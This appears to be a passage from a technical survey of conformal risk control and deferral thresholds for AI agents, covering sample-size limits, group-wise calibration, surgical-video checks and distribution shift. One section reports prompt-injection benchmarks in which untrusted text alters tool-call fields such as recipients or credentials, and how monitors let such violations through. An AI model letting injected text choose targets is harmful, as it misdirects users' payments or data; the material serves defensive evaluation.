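2. This ideal threshold doesn't depend on which case is the new one. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is an accepted error is at most 20/1,000, or 2%.
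3. The real threshold lets through at most 19 errors among the calibration cases, and therefore at most 20 in the pool. It can't be looser than the ideal threshold, which is the loosest with that property.
4. A stricter threshold never turns a deferral into an accepted error. The real threshold's risk is therefore also at most 2%.

The method uses nearly all of the risk budget. If no two scores are equal and the pool always contains at least 20 errors, the average overall risk is exactly 2%. Rounding can leave more of the budget unused when the calibration set is small. With 120 cases and the same budget, the rule allows one accepted error, and the average risk is at most 2/121, or about 1.65%.

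Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, used some of the leftover risk budget without weakening the guarantee. In a test on image classification with prediction sets, 50 calibration cases and a 15% budget, their method raised the average risk from 14.21% to 14.95% and shrank the sets by 17%.

### Which risk each method bounds

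The four methods can lead to different decisions on the same data. The last column of this table shows what the agent accepts in the four-band example with a 5% cap and, where it applies, a delta of 5%.

| Method | Error rate it bounds | Guarantee | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Selective | High-probability | A, B |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Overall | High-probability | A, B |
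| Learn then Test | Either | High-probability | A, B |
| Conformal risk control | Overall | In expectation | A, B, C |

Conformal risk control allows 49 accepted errors here, and A, B and C contain only 41. It accepts 100 more actions than the other methods, but gives a weaker guarantee about the particular threshold it chooses.

The difference between overall and selective risk can be large in practice. Chen and Li applied conformal risk control to a language model that solves mathematics problems within a fixed length of output. On the Omni-MATH benchmark, with a risk budget of 6.5%, the model stayed within the budget by submitting wrong answers to 5.8% of problems. But it submitted right answers to only about 16.6%, so roughly one in four submitted answers was wrong. Chen and Li state that their bound doesn't cover the error rate among submitted answers.

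### Why selective risk is harder

Selective risk is harder to bound than overall risk because its denominator, the number of accepted cases, changes with the threshold and the sample. A stricter threshold can therefore raise the measured selective risk. If an agent accepts ten actions, one of them wrong, and the stricter threshold then defers one of the correct ones, the measured risk rises from 1/10 to 1/9.

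The high-probability methods handle the random denominator by using only the accepted cases. For a fixed threshold, these are a random sample of the cases that the threshold would accept, so the binomial bound applies to them. The proof of conformal risk control cannot use this approach. It counts errors in a pool of known size, and its last step requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter.

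Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows the problem by writing the cap on selective risk as a loss. The loss is 1 for an accepted error, 0 for an accepted correct case and alpha for a deferral. By the same rearrangement as in the proof of the optimal capped rule, the average loss is at most alpha exactly when the selective risk is at most alpha. But when the threshold tightens past a correct case, the loss for that case rises from 0 to alpha, so the loss isn't monotone.

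*Conformal Risk Control* suggests repairing almost monotone losses by replacing each loss with the worst value it takes at the current setting or any stricter one. This is useless for selective risk. The strictest setting defers every case, so the replacement loss for each case is at least alpha. The average is then at least alpha even with no errors, and adding 1/(n + 1) for the unseen case always puts the total over the budget, so the agent would defer everything.

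Sometimes a designer can make the loss monotone by changing the system. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) uses a language model to translate instructions for a vehicle into formal requirements, and a program then tries to build a controller from them. The strictness setting is the number of alternative translations the controller must satisfy. If the program fails to build a controller at one level, the system also abstains at all stricter levels, so raising the setting can't bring back a wrong controller. The resulting guarantee again covers overall risk.

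### Guarantees without monotonicity

Ignoring the monotonicity requirement can push the expected risk well above the budget. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse a case with many unsafe settings, which have independent errors, and one completely safe setting at the strict end. Suppose every unsafe setting has a true risk of 20%, the budget is 10% and there are 100 calibration cases. An unsafe setting passes if it shows nine errors or fewer, which has a probability of 0.23%. By their formula, the expected risk of the chosen setting is about 4% with 100 unsafe settings but about 18% with 1,000, because at least one of the 1,000 will probably pass by luck.

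The problem is usually milder with real thresholds, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases and their error counts move together. The example still shows why a finer grid of thresholds can require more data. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that, with m settings and independent cases, the expected loss exceeds alpha by at most an amount of order √(log m / n), provided that the strictest setting is safe on average. They also prove that the rule can't do better than this order in the worst case.

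A developer can compensate by aiming for a lower target, but the correction can be large. With 100 settings, it is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 cases, 1.8 points for 10,000 and 0.6 points for 100,000. The correction for 1,000 cases is larger than an entire 5% budget.

Angelopoulos studies how much the chosen threshold depends on any one case, and splits the proof of conformal risk control into two parts. The first shows that monotone losses make the procedure stable, meaning that adding or removing one case does not raise the average loss. The second shows that stability is enough to control the risk. The second part also applies to other procedures that are nearly stable. If leaving out one case raises the average loss by at most beta, the risk is at most alpha + beta.

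For selective risk, beta depends on how many places in the ranking the threshold can move when one case is removed. The threshold barely moves if the score ranks cases well, because the running error rate then crosses the cap quickly. It can move a long way if the error rate stays close to the cap over a long stretch of the ranking. With a 10% cap and 1,000 cases, an average maximum shift of three places gives a beta of about half a percentage point.

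Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimated beta was 0.006. Accuracy was just under 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. *Learn then Test*, with delta set to 10%, deferred considerably more cases, as expected given its stronger guarantee.

Angelopoulos estimates beta by resampling the calibration data and has no proof that this estimate is reliable, so the corrected procedure lacks a complete finite-sample guarantee. His corollary for selective accuracy also adds beta directly to the error rate, although converting the loss back into a ratio requires dividing beta by the acceptance rate first. This division makes little difference at an acceptance rate of 80%, but at 5% it makes the correction 20 times as large.

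Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, also avoid assuming monotonicity. They search from the safe end of the range and rely on a related kind of stability.

### A joint certificate for risk, acceptance and utility

In June 2026, Yu and Liu published a certificate that covers utility as well as the selective risk and the acceptance rate. Utility here is the average value of accepted cases minus the fixed penalty for deferrals. Their system uses one threshold to adjust the model's output and another to decide whether to accept it.

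The developer splits the data into three parts, trains the model on one, uses another to fix the candidate pairs of thresholds, and reserves the last for certification. For every pair, the procedure computes an upper bound on the selective risk and lower bounds on the acceptance rate and the utility. With probability 1 − delta, all these bounds hold simultaneously, so the procedure can discard every pair that fails the risk cap or the acceptance floor and choose the remaining pair with the highest lower bound on utility.

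The main technical difficulty is again that selective risk is calculated by dividing by the acceptance rate. A bound based only on the range of the loss has a margin that doesn't shrink when the agent accepts fewer cases, so with a minimum acceptance rate of 4%, the division multiplies that margin by 25. Yu and Liu instead use the observed variance, which is small when most cases are deferrals, because deferrals add no loss. This reduces the multiplier to 5, the square root of 25.

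This improvement is relative to a weak baseline. A binomial bound on the accepted cases alone, like the one Geifman and El-Yaniv used, already scales in the better way. On ImageNet, Yu and Liu's risk margins were 50 to 300 times narrower than those of the range-based method, which gave no useful bound there. They were about ten times narrower than those of a method that did give a useful bound, except at the highest acceptance rate, where the two tied. On COCO, an image-segmentation benchmark, the certificate extended the range of certifiable acceptance rates by 22 percentage points. On ADE20K, another segmentation benchmark, a simpler bound did better.

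The acceptance floor is useful but not new. *Learn then Test* could already combine one with a risk cap, although Yu and Liu's comparison table lists selective risk as not applicable to that method. The guarantee on utility is new, but it mostly concerns the candidate pairs that pass. Yu and Liu also give a bound comparing their choice with the best policy someone with full knowledge could pick, but it is uninformative at their main operating points.

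### How many cases a guarantee needs

Even when the calibration set contains no accepted errors, its size n limits how small the error budget alpha can be. Conformal risk control then requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ alpha, so with 999 cases the smallest possible budget is 0.1%. In their 2024 textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues require alpha − (1 − alpha)/n > 0, which rearranges to nearly the same limit.

A better method could not avoid this limit while assuming only exchangeability. Suppose n + 1 cases all have the same score and exactly one is wrong. With probability 1/(n + 1), the wrong one is the new case and the calibration set has no errors. Any rule that accepts new cases after an error-free calibration set will then accept the error, so its risk is at least 1/(n + 1). If the draws are also independent, a rule that accepts everything after an error-free calibration set, and nothing otherwise,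 has an average risk of at most about 0.37/(n + 1). The required number of cases still grows in proportion to 1/alpha.

High-probability guarantees need more data. If a threshold accepts m calibration cases without an error, the binomial formula reduces to (1 − b)^m. The threshold therefore passes only if

(1 − alpha)^m ≤ delta.

With alpha and delta both at 10%, the developer needs at least 22 error-free cases, because 0.9^21 is 0.109, which exceeds delta, and 0.9^22 is 0.098. If the developer tests ten thresholds at once and divides delta by ten, the minimum rises to 44. The table also gives the minimum for stricter budgets.

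| Alpha | Delta | In expectation | High-probability, one threshold | High-probability, ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 5% | 19 | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 5% | 99 | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 999 | 2,995 | 5,296 |

Testing more thresholds requires fairly few extra cases, because the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds. However, a budget ten times smaller requires about ten times as many cases.

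These numbers are also best cases. With alpha and delta at 10%, a single error raises the number of cases needed for one threshold from 22 to 38. For selective risk, only accepted cases count, so if the agent accepts a fifth of its actions, getting 22 accepted cases takes about 110 labelled ones.

Fixed sequence testing avoids the correction for ten thresholds, but it can fail when the strictest threshold accepts too few calibration cases. If that threshold accepts only 15, all of them correct, its p-value is 0.9^15, or 0.21, and the procedure stops without certifying anything, even if looser thresholds would have passed easily. In their ImageNet experiment with *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 calibration cases. With a 1% error budget and a delta of 5%, the sequence would have to start at a threshold that accepts at least 299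 cases. With a budget of one error in a million, it would have to accept about three million.

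## How an average guarantee lets failures gather in the cases that matter, 2003 to 2026

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 actions in the four-band example are payments. With a 5% cap on overall risk, conformal risk control accepts bands A, B and C, which contain 41 errors. All 41 could be payments, in which case the agent would get 41% of its payments wrong and still meet the 5% cap.

### The alpha/p bound

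Let p be a group's share of all cases, and let R_g be the overall risk within the group. Accepted errors in the group make up p × R_g of all cases. They are only part of the accepted errors, so

p × R_g ≤ alpha, and therefore R_g ≤ alpha/p.

The bound is tight, because the two sides are equal if the agent uses its whole error budget and every accepted error falls in the group. For the payments, the bound is 5% divided by 10%, or 50%. If a group makes up 5% of cases or less, the bound is at least 100%, so a 5% budget allows the agent to get every case in that group wrong.

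The same argument works for selective risk, with p as the group's share of *accepted* cases. If the agent defers most of the group's cases, this share can be much smaller than the group's share of all cases.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a method with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients but never for patients under 25. The average guarantee allows this if few enough patients are under 25.

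### Deferral can widen the gap between groups

A score that works equally well everywhere would avoid these worst cases, but real scores often don't. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) examined five datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading cues. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

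Average accuracy among accepted cases rose on all five datasets as the models deferred more, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, accepting 50% of cases instead of all of them raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model deferred more. Results on the other three datasets were mixed.

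Jones and colleagues explain this with a signed confidence, or margin, which is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. Deferring uncertain cases removes those with margins near zero. The cases that remain are mainly correct answers if most of the group's margins are positive, and mainly confident mistakes if most are negative.

Suppose the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In a group with a mean of 1, the model is right in 84% of cases. Deferring every case with a confidence below 1 raises its accuracy to 96% on the cases it accepts. In a group with a mean of −0.25, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%.

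The second group's overall risk also falls, from 60% to 23%, because deferring never adds an accepted error. A developer who tracks only overall risk would see progress in both groups, even though accepted answers in the second group are less reliable than before.

Training can reduce the problem. Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, which made accuracy more similar across groups. Deferring then consistently helped the worst groups. But this training requires a group label for every training case.

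### Why no method can protect every single case

A stricter guarantee would keep the conditional risk of every case within the budget, so that no group's risk could exceed it. Building on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, Vovk proved that no useful method can do this for all probability distributions if inputs practically never repeat. His theorem concerns prediction sets, but it also covers deferral, because "accept" can be represented as the set containing only "right", and "defer" as the set containing both "right" and "wrong". The set then misses the truth exactly when the agent accepts a wrong action.

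The argument for deferral goes roughly as follows.

1. Suppose a rule accepts actions on a certain kind of screen with a probability above alpha, taken over possible calibration sets.
2. Pick a collection of such screens so rare that 1,000 calibration cases will almost certainly include none of them.
3. Imagine a second world that is identical to the first, except that every action on those screens is wrong. The calibration data almost always look the same in both worlds, so the rule accepts these actions about equally often.
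4. In the second world, each of these acceptances is an error. The conditional risk on those screens is therefore above alpha, which breaks the guarantee.

A rule with this guarantee can therefore accept a given case at most alpha of the time. If alpha is 5%, the rule has to defer at least 95% of the time, even if the agent is always right. Accepting a random 5% of actions without using the score would also satisfy the guarantee. If the guarantee instead limits the probability of error *given* acceptance, the rule can't accept such cases at all.

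The result depends on making no assumptions about the distribution. If a developer makes an assumption such as smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar risks, data from neighbouring cases become informative. Barber and colleagues mention methods that use smoothness and become more accurate as data accumulate. But the developer then has to rely on the assumption, which can fail for commands because changing a single word can make a safe command harmful.

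Inputs that repeat are also exempt. If an agent often receives the same form with exactly the same entries, those cases can have their own calibration set. In the four-band example, a developer could calibrate each band separately to control the risk within each band, but the conditional risks of individual actions in a band would still be unknown.

### Protecting every large group is nearly as hard

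Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement: protecting every group that makes up at least a share p of the population, however the group is defined. The alpha/p bound gives a simple way to do this, because a method that keeps the overall risk below alpha × p also keeps the risk in every such group below alpha. Limiting risk to 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases would require an overall limit of 0.5%.

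They proved that, for continuous inputs, no method can do essentially better than this, as measured by the average length of its prediction intervals. The reason is easiest to see when the input completely determines whether an action is right. The accepted errors then form a group that someone could define from the inputs alone. If they make up less than a fraction p of all cases, adding other cases brings the group up to size p, and its error rate is the overall risk divided by p. That rate is below alpha only if the overall risk is below alpha × p. A finite sample of inputs that never repeat can't rule out that the input completely determines whether an action is right.

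In the four-band example, a budget of 0.5% allows only four accepted errors among the 1,000 calibration cases, and band A alone contains six. If the score can't separate the actions within band A, the agent has to defer everything. Under the original 5% budget, it could accept 950 actions.

Protecting only groups chosen in advance is easier, provided the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. One natural choice is every neighbourhood of similar cases, such as all patients whose records lie within some distance of a given patient's. With n labelled cases, Barber and colleagues show that protecting all such neighbourhoods is no easier than protecting all groups once the inputs have at least 2n + 1 dimensions. Their result is for a slightly stronger guarantee that also covers exchangeable data. A phone screenshot has millions of pixel values, so a developer with 1,000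 labelled screens would need a far simpler notion of similarity.

### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest collection is a short list of groups that don't overlap. *Mondrian Confidence Machine*, a 2003 technical report by Vovk and three colleagues, describes how to calibrate each group separately. The name refers to the painter Piet Mondrian, who divided canvases into rectangles. The developer sorts the calibration cases into groups, runs the usual procedure within each one, and applies each group's threshold to new cases from that group.

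The original proof applies within each group almost unchanged, because if all the cases are exchangeable, so are the cases in any one group. Each group can also have its own allowed error rate, which Vovk notes is often useful. For example, a spam filter does more harm by discarding a real email than by letting an advertisement through.

With conformal risk control, a 5% budget for each group in the payments example allows four accepted errors among the 100 payments and 44 among the other 900 actions. The total of 48 is only one fewer than the 49 allowed when the developer calibrates all the actions together, but errors on payments can no longer use up the budget for the other actions.

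The main drawback is that each group now needs the minimum number of calibration cases, about 1/alpha for a guarantee in expectation. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove that if a group has fewer, a valid deterministic rule that uses only that group's data must choose its most cautious setting whatever the data look like. Their proof assumes that the rule ignores the order of the calibration cases and can choose any threshold in an interval.

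A group just above the minimum size gets a valid but unreliable threshold. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) recommends about 100 cases per group for stable results. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), the smallest group had 32 calibration cases and the largest 355. With independent cases and a 10% error budget, the true error rate would have a standard deviation across calibration sets of about 5 percentage points in the smallest group and 1.6 in the largest. Even if the guarantee holds on average for the smallest group, the threshold actually in use could therefore have a true error rate of 15% or more.

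The number of groups also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether an action spends money or contacts a stranger, define 1,024 combinations, and most of them would have few or no calibration cases. Aldirawi and Guo avoid this by calibrating once for each attribute. They work with prediction sets, but the equivalent rule for an agent is that an action must pass the threshold of every group it belongs to. If the agent accepts a wrong payment to a stranger, that payment has passed both the payment threshold and the stranger threshold, so it already counts against each group's error budget. This rule makes the agent more cautious, because every action must pass the strictest threshold that applies to it.

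### Tool calls with fields of unequal importance

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, applied separate calibration to agents that call software tools. A tool call has several fields, such as the recipient, body and any attachment of an email. They gave each field a role, such as *target* (a recipient or payment account), *credential*, *command* or *content*. A field counts as violated if text from an untrusted source changed its value against the user's intent. Untrusted text may legitimately influence an email's content but should never choose its recipient.

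About 12% of fields in the tests were targets. A 1% violation budget across all fields could therefore allow violations in about 8% of targets, by the alpha/p bound (1% / 12%).

They also prove that a system calibrated only on totals can't certify a rare role unless it becomes much stricter. Suppose every call has ten fields, one of which is a target, and every bad call has one violated field. In one world the violated field is always the target, and in another it is always a content field. The risk scores have the same distribution in both, and each bad call that goes through adds a loss of one tenth. A system that learns only from the scores and these losses behaves identically in the two worlds. If it lets through violations in 1% of all fields, 10% of targets are violated in the first world and none in the second. To guarantee a limit of 1% for targets, it has to reduce the total to 0.1%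 in both worlds.

This result applies because the calibration data don't record which field was wrong. A developer who has labelled each field can use those labels, as Rahman and colleagues do by giving each role its own threshold.

They tested the method on recorded runs of six language models on AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. With GPT-4o and a single 10% budget for all fields, the method allowed violations in 10.5% of target fields, compared with 0% with separate budgets.

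The contrast somewhat overstates the benefit of separate calibration, because the separate budget for targets was only 1%. The 10.5% also comes from a single split of the data into calibration and test cases. Another of their tables, which averages over 20 splits, gives 5.0% for GPT-4o with the same 10% budget, possibly with a different risk score. That is still five times the limit they wanted for targets. An observed rate of 0% on one split is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

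A fairer comparison is between methods that all aim for 1% violations among targets. Rahman and colleagues tried several single-threshold methods, including some that gave more weight to errors in rare or risky roles. Each either exceeded the limit, with violation rates of up to 21.2%, or reduced task success to 0.4% on one model. Separate thresholds kept the average violation rate between 0% and 0.3% on all six models.

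The result on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, was close to the theoretical worst case. Under a 10% total budget, only 2.9% of all fields were both violated and allowed, but these included every attacked target field.

Separate budgets made the agents much less useful. Averaged over the six models, the agents completed 35.1% of tasks with no safeguard. When the system rejected every flagged call, they completed 27.4% with one budget for all fields and only 9.9% with separate budgets. With separate budgets, the system also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields. Restoring flagged fields to a trusted value, instead of rejecting the call, raised the success rate with separate budgets to 25.2%. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they don't show whether an agent could have finished the task another way after a block.

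Credentials were too rare to certify separately. Each calibration set contained between 0 and 22, depending on the model and how the data was split. The smallest budget that the data could support averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, where some calibration sets had no credentials. All six models together supplied only about 91 credential fields, while a high-probability guarantee at 1% would have needed about 300.

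Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pooled group was large enough for a 1% budget, and they observed no credential violations in it. But the budget limits only the group's average, so violations could still concentrate in credentials. For GPT-4o, the pooled group had about 500 calibration fields, of which at most 22, or 4.4%, were credentials. At best, then, a 1% budget for the group guarantees that no more than about 23% of credentials are violated. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this and describe credentials as empirically controlled, without a certificate of their own.

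### Surgical videos on which experts disagree

The agent can see a field's role when it acts, but *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) studies a group that nobody can recognise at the moment of decision. During keyhole surgery to remove a gallbladder, the surgeon should expose the anatomy clearly before placing the first clip, because cutting the wrong duct causes lasting injury. This clear exposure is called the critical view of safety. An automated check analyses the video and either confirms that the view is sufficient or defers by prompting the surgeon to keep verifying.

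Three experts rated each video, and the majority decided whether the view was sufficient. Xiang and colleagues call a video *disputed* if two experts found the view insufficient and one found it sufficient. In the development data, 135 of the 495 insufficient videos (27%) were disputed. The standard method sets the threshold so that the system wrongly confirms at most 10% of insufficient videos on average. By the alpha/p bound, the system could then wrongly confirm up to 37% of disputed videos.

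Two theorems explain why errors gather there. Both assume that the three raters were drawn at random from a larger pool of experts. Each video has a hidden level of support, which is the number of experts in the pool who would find the view sufficient. A video that satisfied one of the three raters probably has more support than one that satisfied none.

The first theorem concerns an ideal recogniser that knows each video's level of support exactly. To confirm as many sufficient videos as possible, it should start with the best-supported videos and work down until it reaches its 10% limit on false confirmations. But the best-supported insufficient videos are the most likely to be disputed. Therefore, among all rules with the same average rate of false confirmations, the rule that confirms the largest number of sufficient videos also falsely confirms the largest number of disputed ones.

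The second theorem adds random noise to the ideal score. As the noise decreases, the system confirms more sufficient videos and fewer insufficient videos that no expert passed, but it also confirms more disputed videos, the insufficient ones that at least one expert passed. Of 100 insufficient videos, 27 are disputed, and the guarantee allows ten to be falsely confirmed. An uninformative score would spread those ten evenly, so about three would be disputed. With the ideal recogniser, about eight would be disputed, according to a model that Xiang and colleagues fitted to the votes.

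The evidence that real recognisers follow this pattern is weaker. Among 11 recognisers on the development data, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the recognisers shared their data and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. On the final test, the less accurate of two recognisers falsely confirmed 12 of 39 disputed videos, against 8 for the more accurate one. The theorem only compares a recogniser with noisier versions of itself, so this result doesn't contradict it, but the result does limit what the theorem can predict about two different products.

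It is also debatable whether the ideal recogniser is less safe. The three raters are only a sample, so their majority can differ from the majority of all the experts. In the fitted model, a majority of the expert pool would reject 56% of the disputed videos confirmed by a recogniser of realistic accuracy, but only 23% of those confirmed by the ideal recogniser. Many of the ideal recogniser's "errors" would therefore be cases in which the small panel was unrepresentative. Xiang and colleagues reply that a check should not confirm a view that a substantial minority of experts would reject. That is a reasonable policy for surgery, but it is a stricter standard than majority opinion.

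Their remedy is to certify one threshold for several groups. For each candidate threshold, they run a binomial test on all insufficient videos, on the disputed ones, and on six groups defined by equipment vendor or country. They also test how often the system confirms a sufficient video before the view is visible. They choose the most permissive threshold that passes every test. Videos need to be labeled as disputed only in the calibration set, because the same threshold applies to all videos in use. With the limit and delta both set to 10%, the system may confirm at most 8 of the 135 disputed calibration videos, or 5.9%.

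Xiang and colleagues fixed the models, thresholds and planned analyses before downloading any test labels, then ran one evaluation on 300 test videos from 18 countries. The main recogniser gave these results.

| Test videos | Standard calibration | Group-wise certification |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed, falsely confirmed | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 |
| Other insufficient, falsely confirmed | 17 of 199 | 5 of 199 |
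| Sufficient, confirmed on time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Confirmations that were correct | 29 of 54 | 8 of 15 |

Standard calibration kept the average rate at 10.5%, close to its target, but the rate for disputed videos was 20.5%, which certification reduced to 5.1%. Because the test included only 39 disputed videos, the upper confidence bound is 15.3%, so the result is consistent with the 10% limit but doesn't establish that the limit was met. No formal guarantee applies exactly to this test, because disputed videos were less common in it than in the development data and videos from the same hospital are not independent.

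The fall in timely confirmations from 35% to 10% comes mostly from the limit on false confirmations of disputed videos. On the development data, the rate was 33% when the threshold had to satisfy only the overall limit and 11% when it had to satisfy both. Since the system can't tell which videos are disputed, it has to apply the stricter threshold to every video. A better recogniser would help, because even with hindsight, no threshold on this one could have confirmed more than 24% of the sufficient test videos while keeping false confirmations of disputed ones within 10%.

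The last row of the table matters most to a surgeon who has just received a confirmation. About half of the confirmations were wrong under either method. Both methods limit the share of *insufficient* videos that the system confirms, not the selective risk. Xiang and colleagues tried to certify the selective risk on the development data, but no threshold could meet even a 30% limit. They present the system as an advisory second check and do not claim it is ready for clinical use.

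### Which groups a developer can protect

The natural response to the alpha/p bound is to give each important group its own error limit. Both studies support this for groups that someone has identified and sampled. Separate limits greatly reduced error rates for target fields and disputed videos, but they also made the agents and the surgical system far less useful.

Naming a group is not enough without data on it, as in the credential example. For a rare group that the system can recognise during use, the simplest solution may be to defer every case. If only ten of the 1,000 actions involve a credential, deferring them all adds at most ten deferrals and avoids relying on a pooled guarantee that gives little assurance about credentials. This would not work for disputed videos, because nobody knows which videos are disputed until the experts have voted.

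The developer also has to choose the groups before looking at the calibration errors. Vovk allows the grouping to depend on the training data, but not on the calibration cases. A developer who notices that most calibration errors involve foreign currencies can create a group for foreign-currency cases, but needs fresh cases to certify it.

Some protection can carry over to groups that the developer did not sample. Xiang and colleagues removed each of 21 vendor and country groups from the calibration data in turn and checked the disputed videos in the missing group. Across all the groups, the certified rule falsely confirmed 5% of these videos and the standard rule 21%. The certified rule probably did well because its threshold still protected disputed videos from other hospitals. The result is encouraging for similar groups, but it does not guarantee protection for a kind of case that is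 missing from the data altogether.

The limit within each protected group is still an average. If a tenth of all payments go to new recipients, a 5% error limit for payments allows up to half of the payments to new recipients to be wrong. The developer can split the group again if someone has thought of the distinction and each new group has enough labelled cases.

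## When deployment differs from the calibration data, 2019 to 2026

The guarantees described so far assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration data. But users may start giving the agent harder tasks, a company may redesign its app, or a developer may release a new version of the agent that behaves differently. Statisticians call such a change a distribution shift. Whether the old labelled cases are still enough to set a good threshold depends on what has changed.

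### A change in the mix and a change in the error rates

With a 5% cap on overall risk, conformal risk control accepts bands A, B and C in the four-band example. Suppose users then give the agent harder tasks, so more of its actions fall in the riskier bands but the error rate within each band stays the same.

| Band | Share wrong | Actions before | Actions after | Weight (after / before) | Wrong after |
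|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 600 | 300 | 0.5 | 3 |
| B | 6% | 250 | 300 | 1.2 | 18 |
| C | 20% | 100 | 250 | 2.5 | 50 |
| D | 50% | 50 | 150 | 3 | 75 |

The agent now makes 71 accepted errors per 1,000 actions instead of 41, so its overall risk is 7.1%. This is a *covariate shift*, in which some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the chance of an error on any given input stays the same. The developer can correct for it without labelling any new actions by weighting each calibration case as shown in the table. The 20 calibration errors in band C then count as 50, and those in A, B and C together count as 71, so the agent can no longer accept C without exceeding the cap. If it accepts only A and B, its overall risk is 2.1%.

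Now suppose the mix stays the same, but an app redesign raises the error rate in band A from 1% to 8%. Band A then contains 48 errors, and the overall risk is 8.3%. This is an *outcome shift*, in which the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. Every band is as common as before, so all the weights are 1 and reweighting changes nothing. The developer has to label new cases even to notice the problem.

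One exception is a *label shift*, in which wrong actions become more common but still look like the wrong actions in the calibration data, and right actions still look like the right ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that reweighting works here too, with weights that depend on the outcome instead of the input. A redesigned app probably wouldn't be a label shift, because it can cause new kinds of mistakes.

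Whether reweighting works also depends on which inputs the weights use. Suppose 50 of the 250 actions in band B are payments, with an 18% error rate, and the other 200 have a 3% error rate. If payments grow to 150 of the 250, the band's error rate rises from 6% to 12%, even though neither kind of action has become riskier. Weights based on both the band and the type of action would correct for this change, but weights based only on the band would not.

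### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the conformal guarantee to this setting. The weight of an input x is the likelihood ratio

w(x) = (probability of x in deployment) / (probability of x in calibration),

with probability densities in place of probabilities if the inputs are continuous. Each of the n calibration cases then gets a share of the total weight:

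share of case i = w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)).

Here x is the new case, whose own share is w(x) divided by the same total.

Weighted conformal prediction goes up the sorted list of scores, adding each case's share of the total weight, and stops when the sum reaches 1 − alpha. The score at that point, called a weighted quantile, replaces the score at a fixed position that the unweighted method uses. The new case's share is added last, as if its score were infinite. If all the weights are equal, every share is 1/(n + 1) and the two methods pick the same score.

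The equivalent rule for deferral is that the shares of the accepted calibration errors, plus the share of the new case, must total at most alpha. With the harder tasks, a new case from band D has the largest weight, 3. The total is then (21 + 3)/1,003, or 2.4%, if the agent accepts bands A and B, and 7.4% if it also accepts C.

The original proof assumes that each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, an input that is three times as common in deployment as in calibration is three times as likely to be the new one as an input that is equally common in both. Each case's probability of being the new one therefore equals its share of the summed deployment-to-calibration frequency ratios, and the proof still holds with these shares in place of equal probabilities.

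Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, using prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. When the test data had not shifted, ordinary intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time, averaged over 5,000 random splits of the data. That share fell to 82.2% when the researchers sampled the test cases to make some inputs more common, and using the correct weights raised it to 90.8%.

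In that test, they knew the weights because they had created the shift. They also tried estimating the weights by training a classifier to distinguish deployment inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives a probability p that an input comes from deployment, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). This requires no outcome labels for the deployment inputs, and it worked well here, with intervals that contained the true value 91.0% of the time.

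The airfoil data have only five input variables. With phone screenshots, a classifier might separate old screens from new ones perfectly from the date alone, which would make the estimated weights useless. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this problem when the shift comes from a change in a simple variable. For example, if only the mix of apps has changed, and each app produces the same kinds of screens as before, the weights can be calculated from the frequency of each app alone.

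### Effective sample size

Reweighting makes the threshold depend more heavily on some calibration cases than on others, which makes it less precise. A common rule of thumb for the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 calibration cases have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 1,900 and their squares to 10,900, so the effective sample size is 1,900²/10,900, or about 331. With a 10% error budget, the standard deviation of the true error rate across calibration sets would rise from a little under 1 percentage point to about 1.6.

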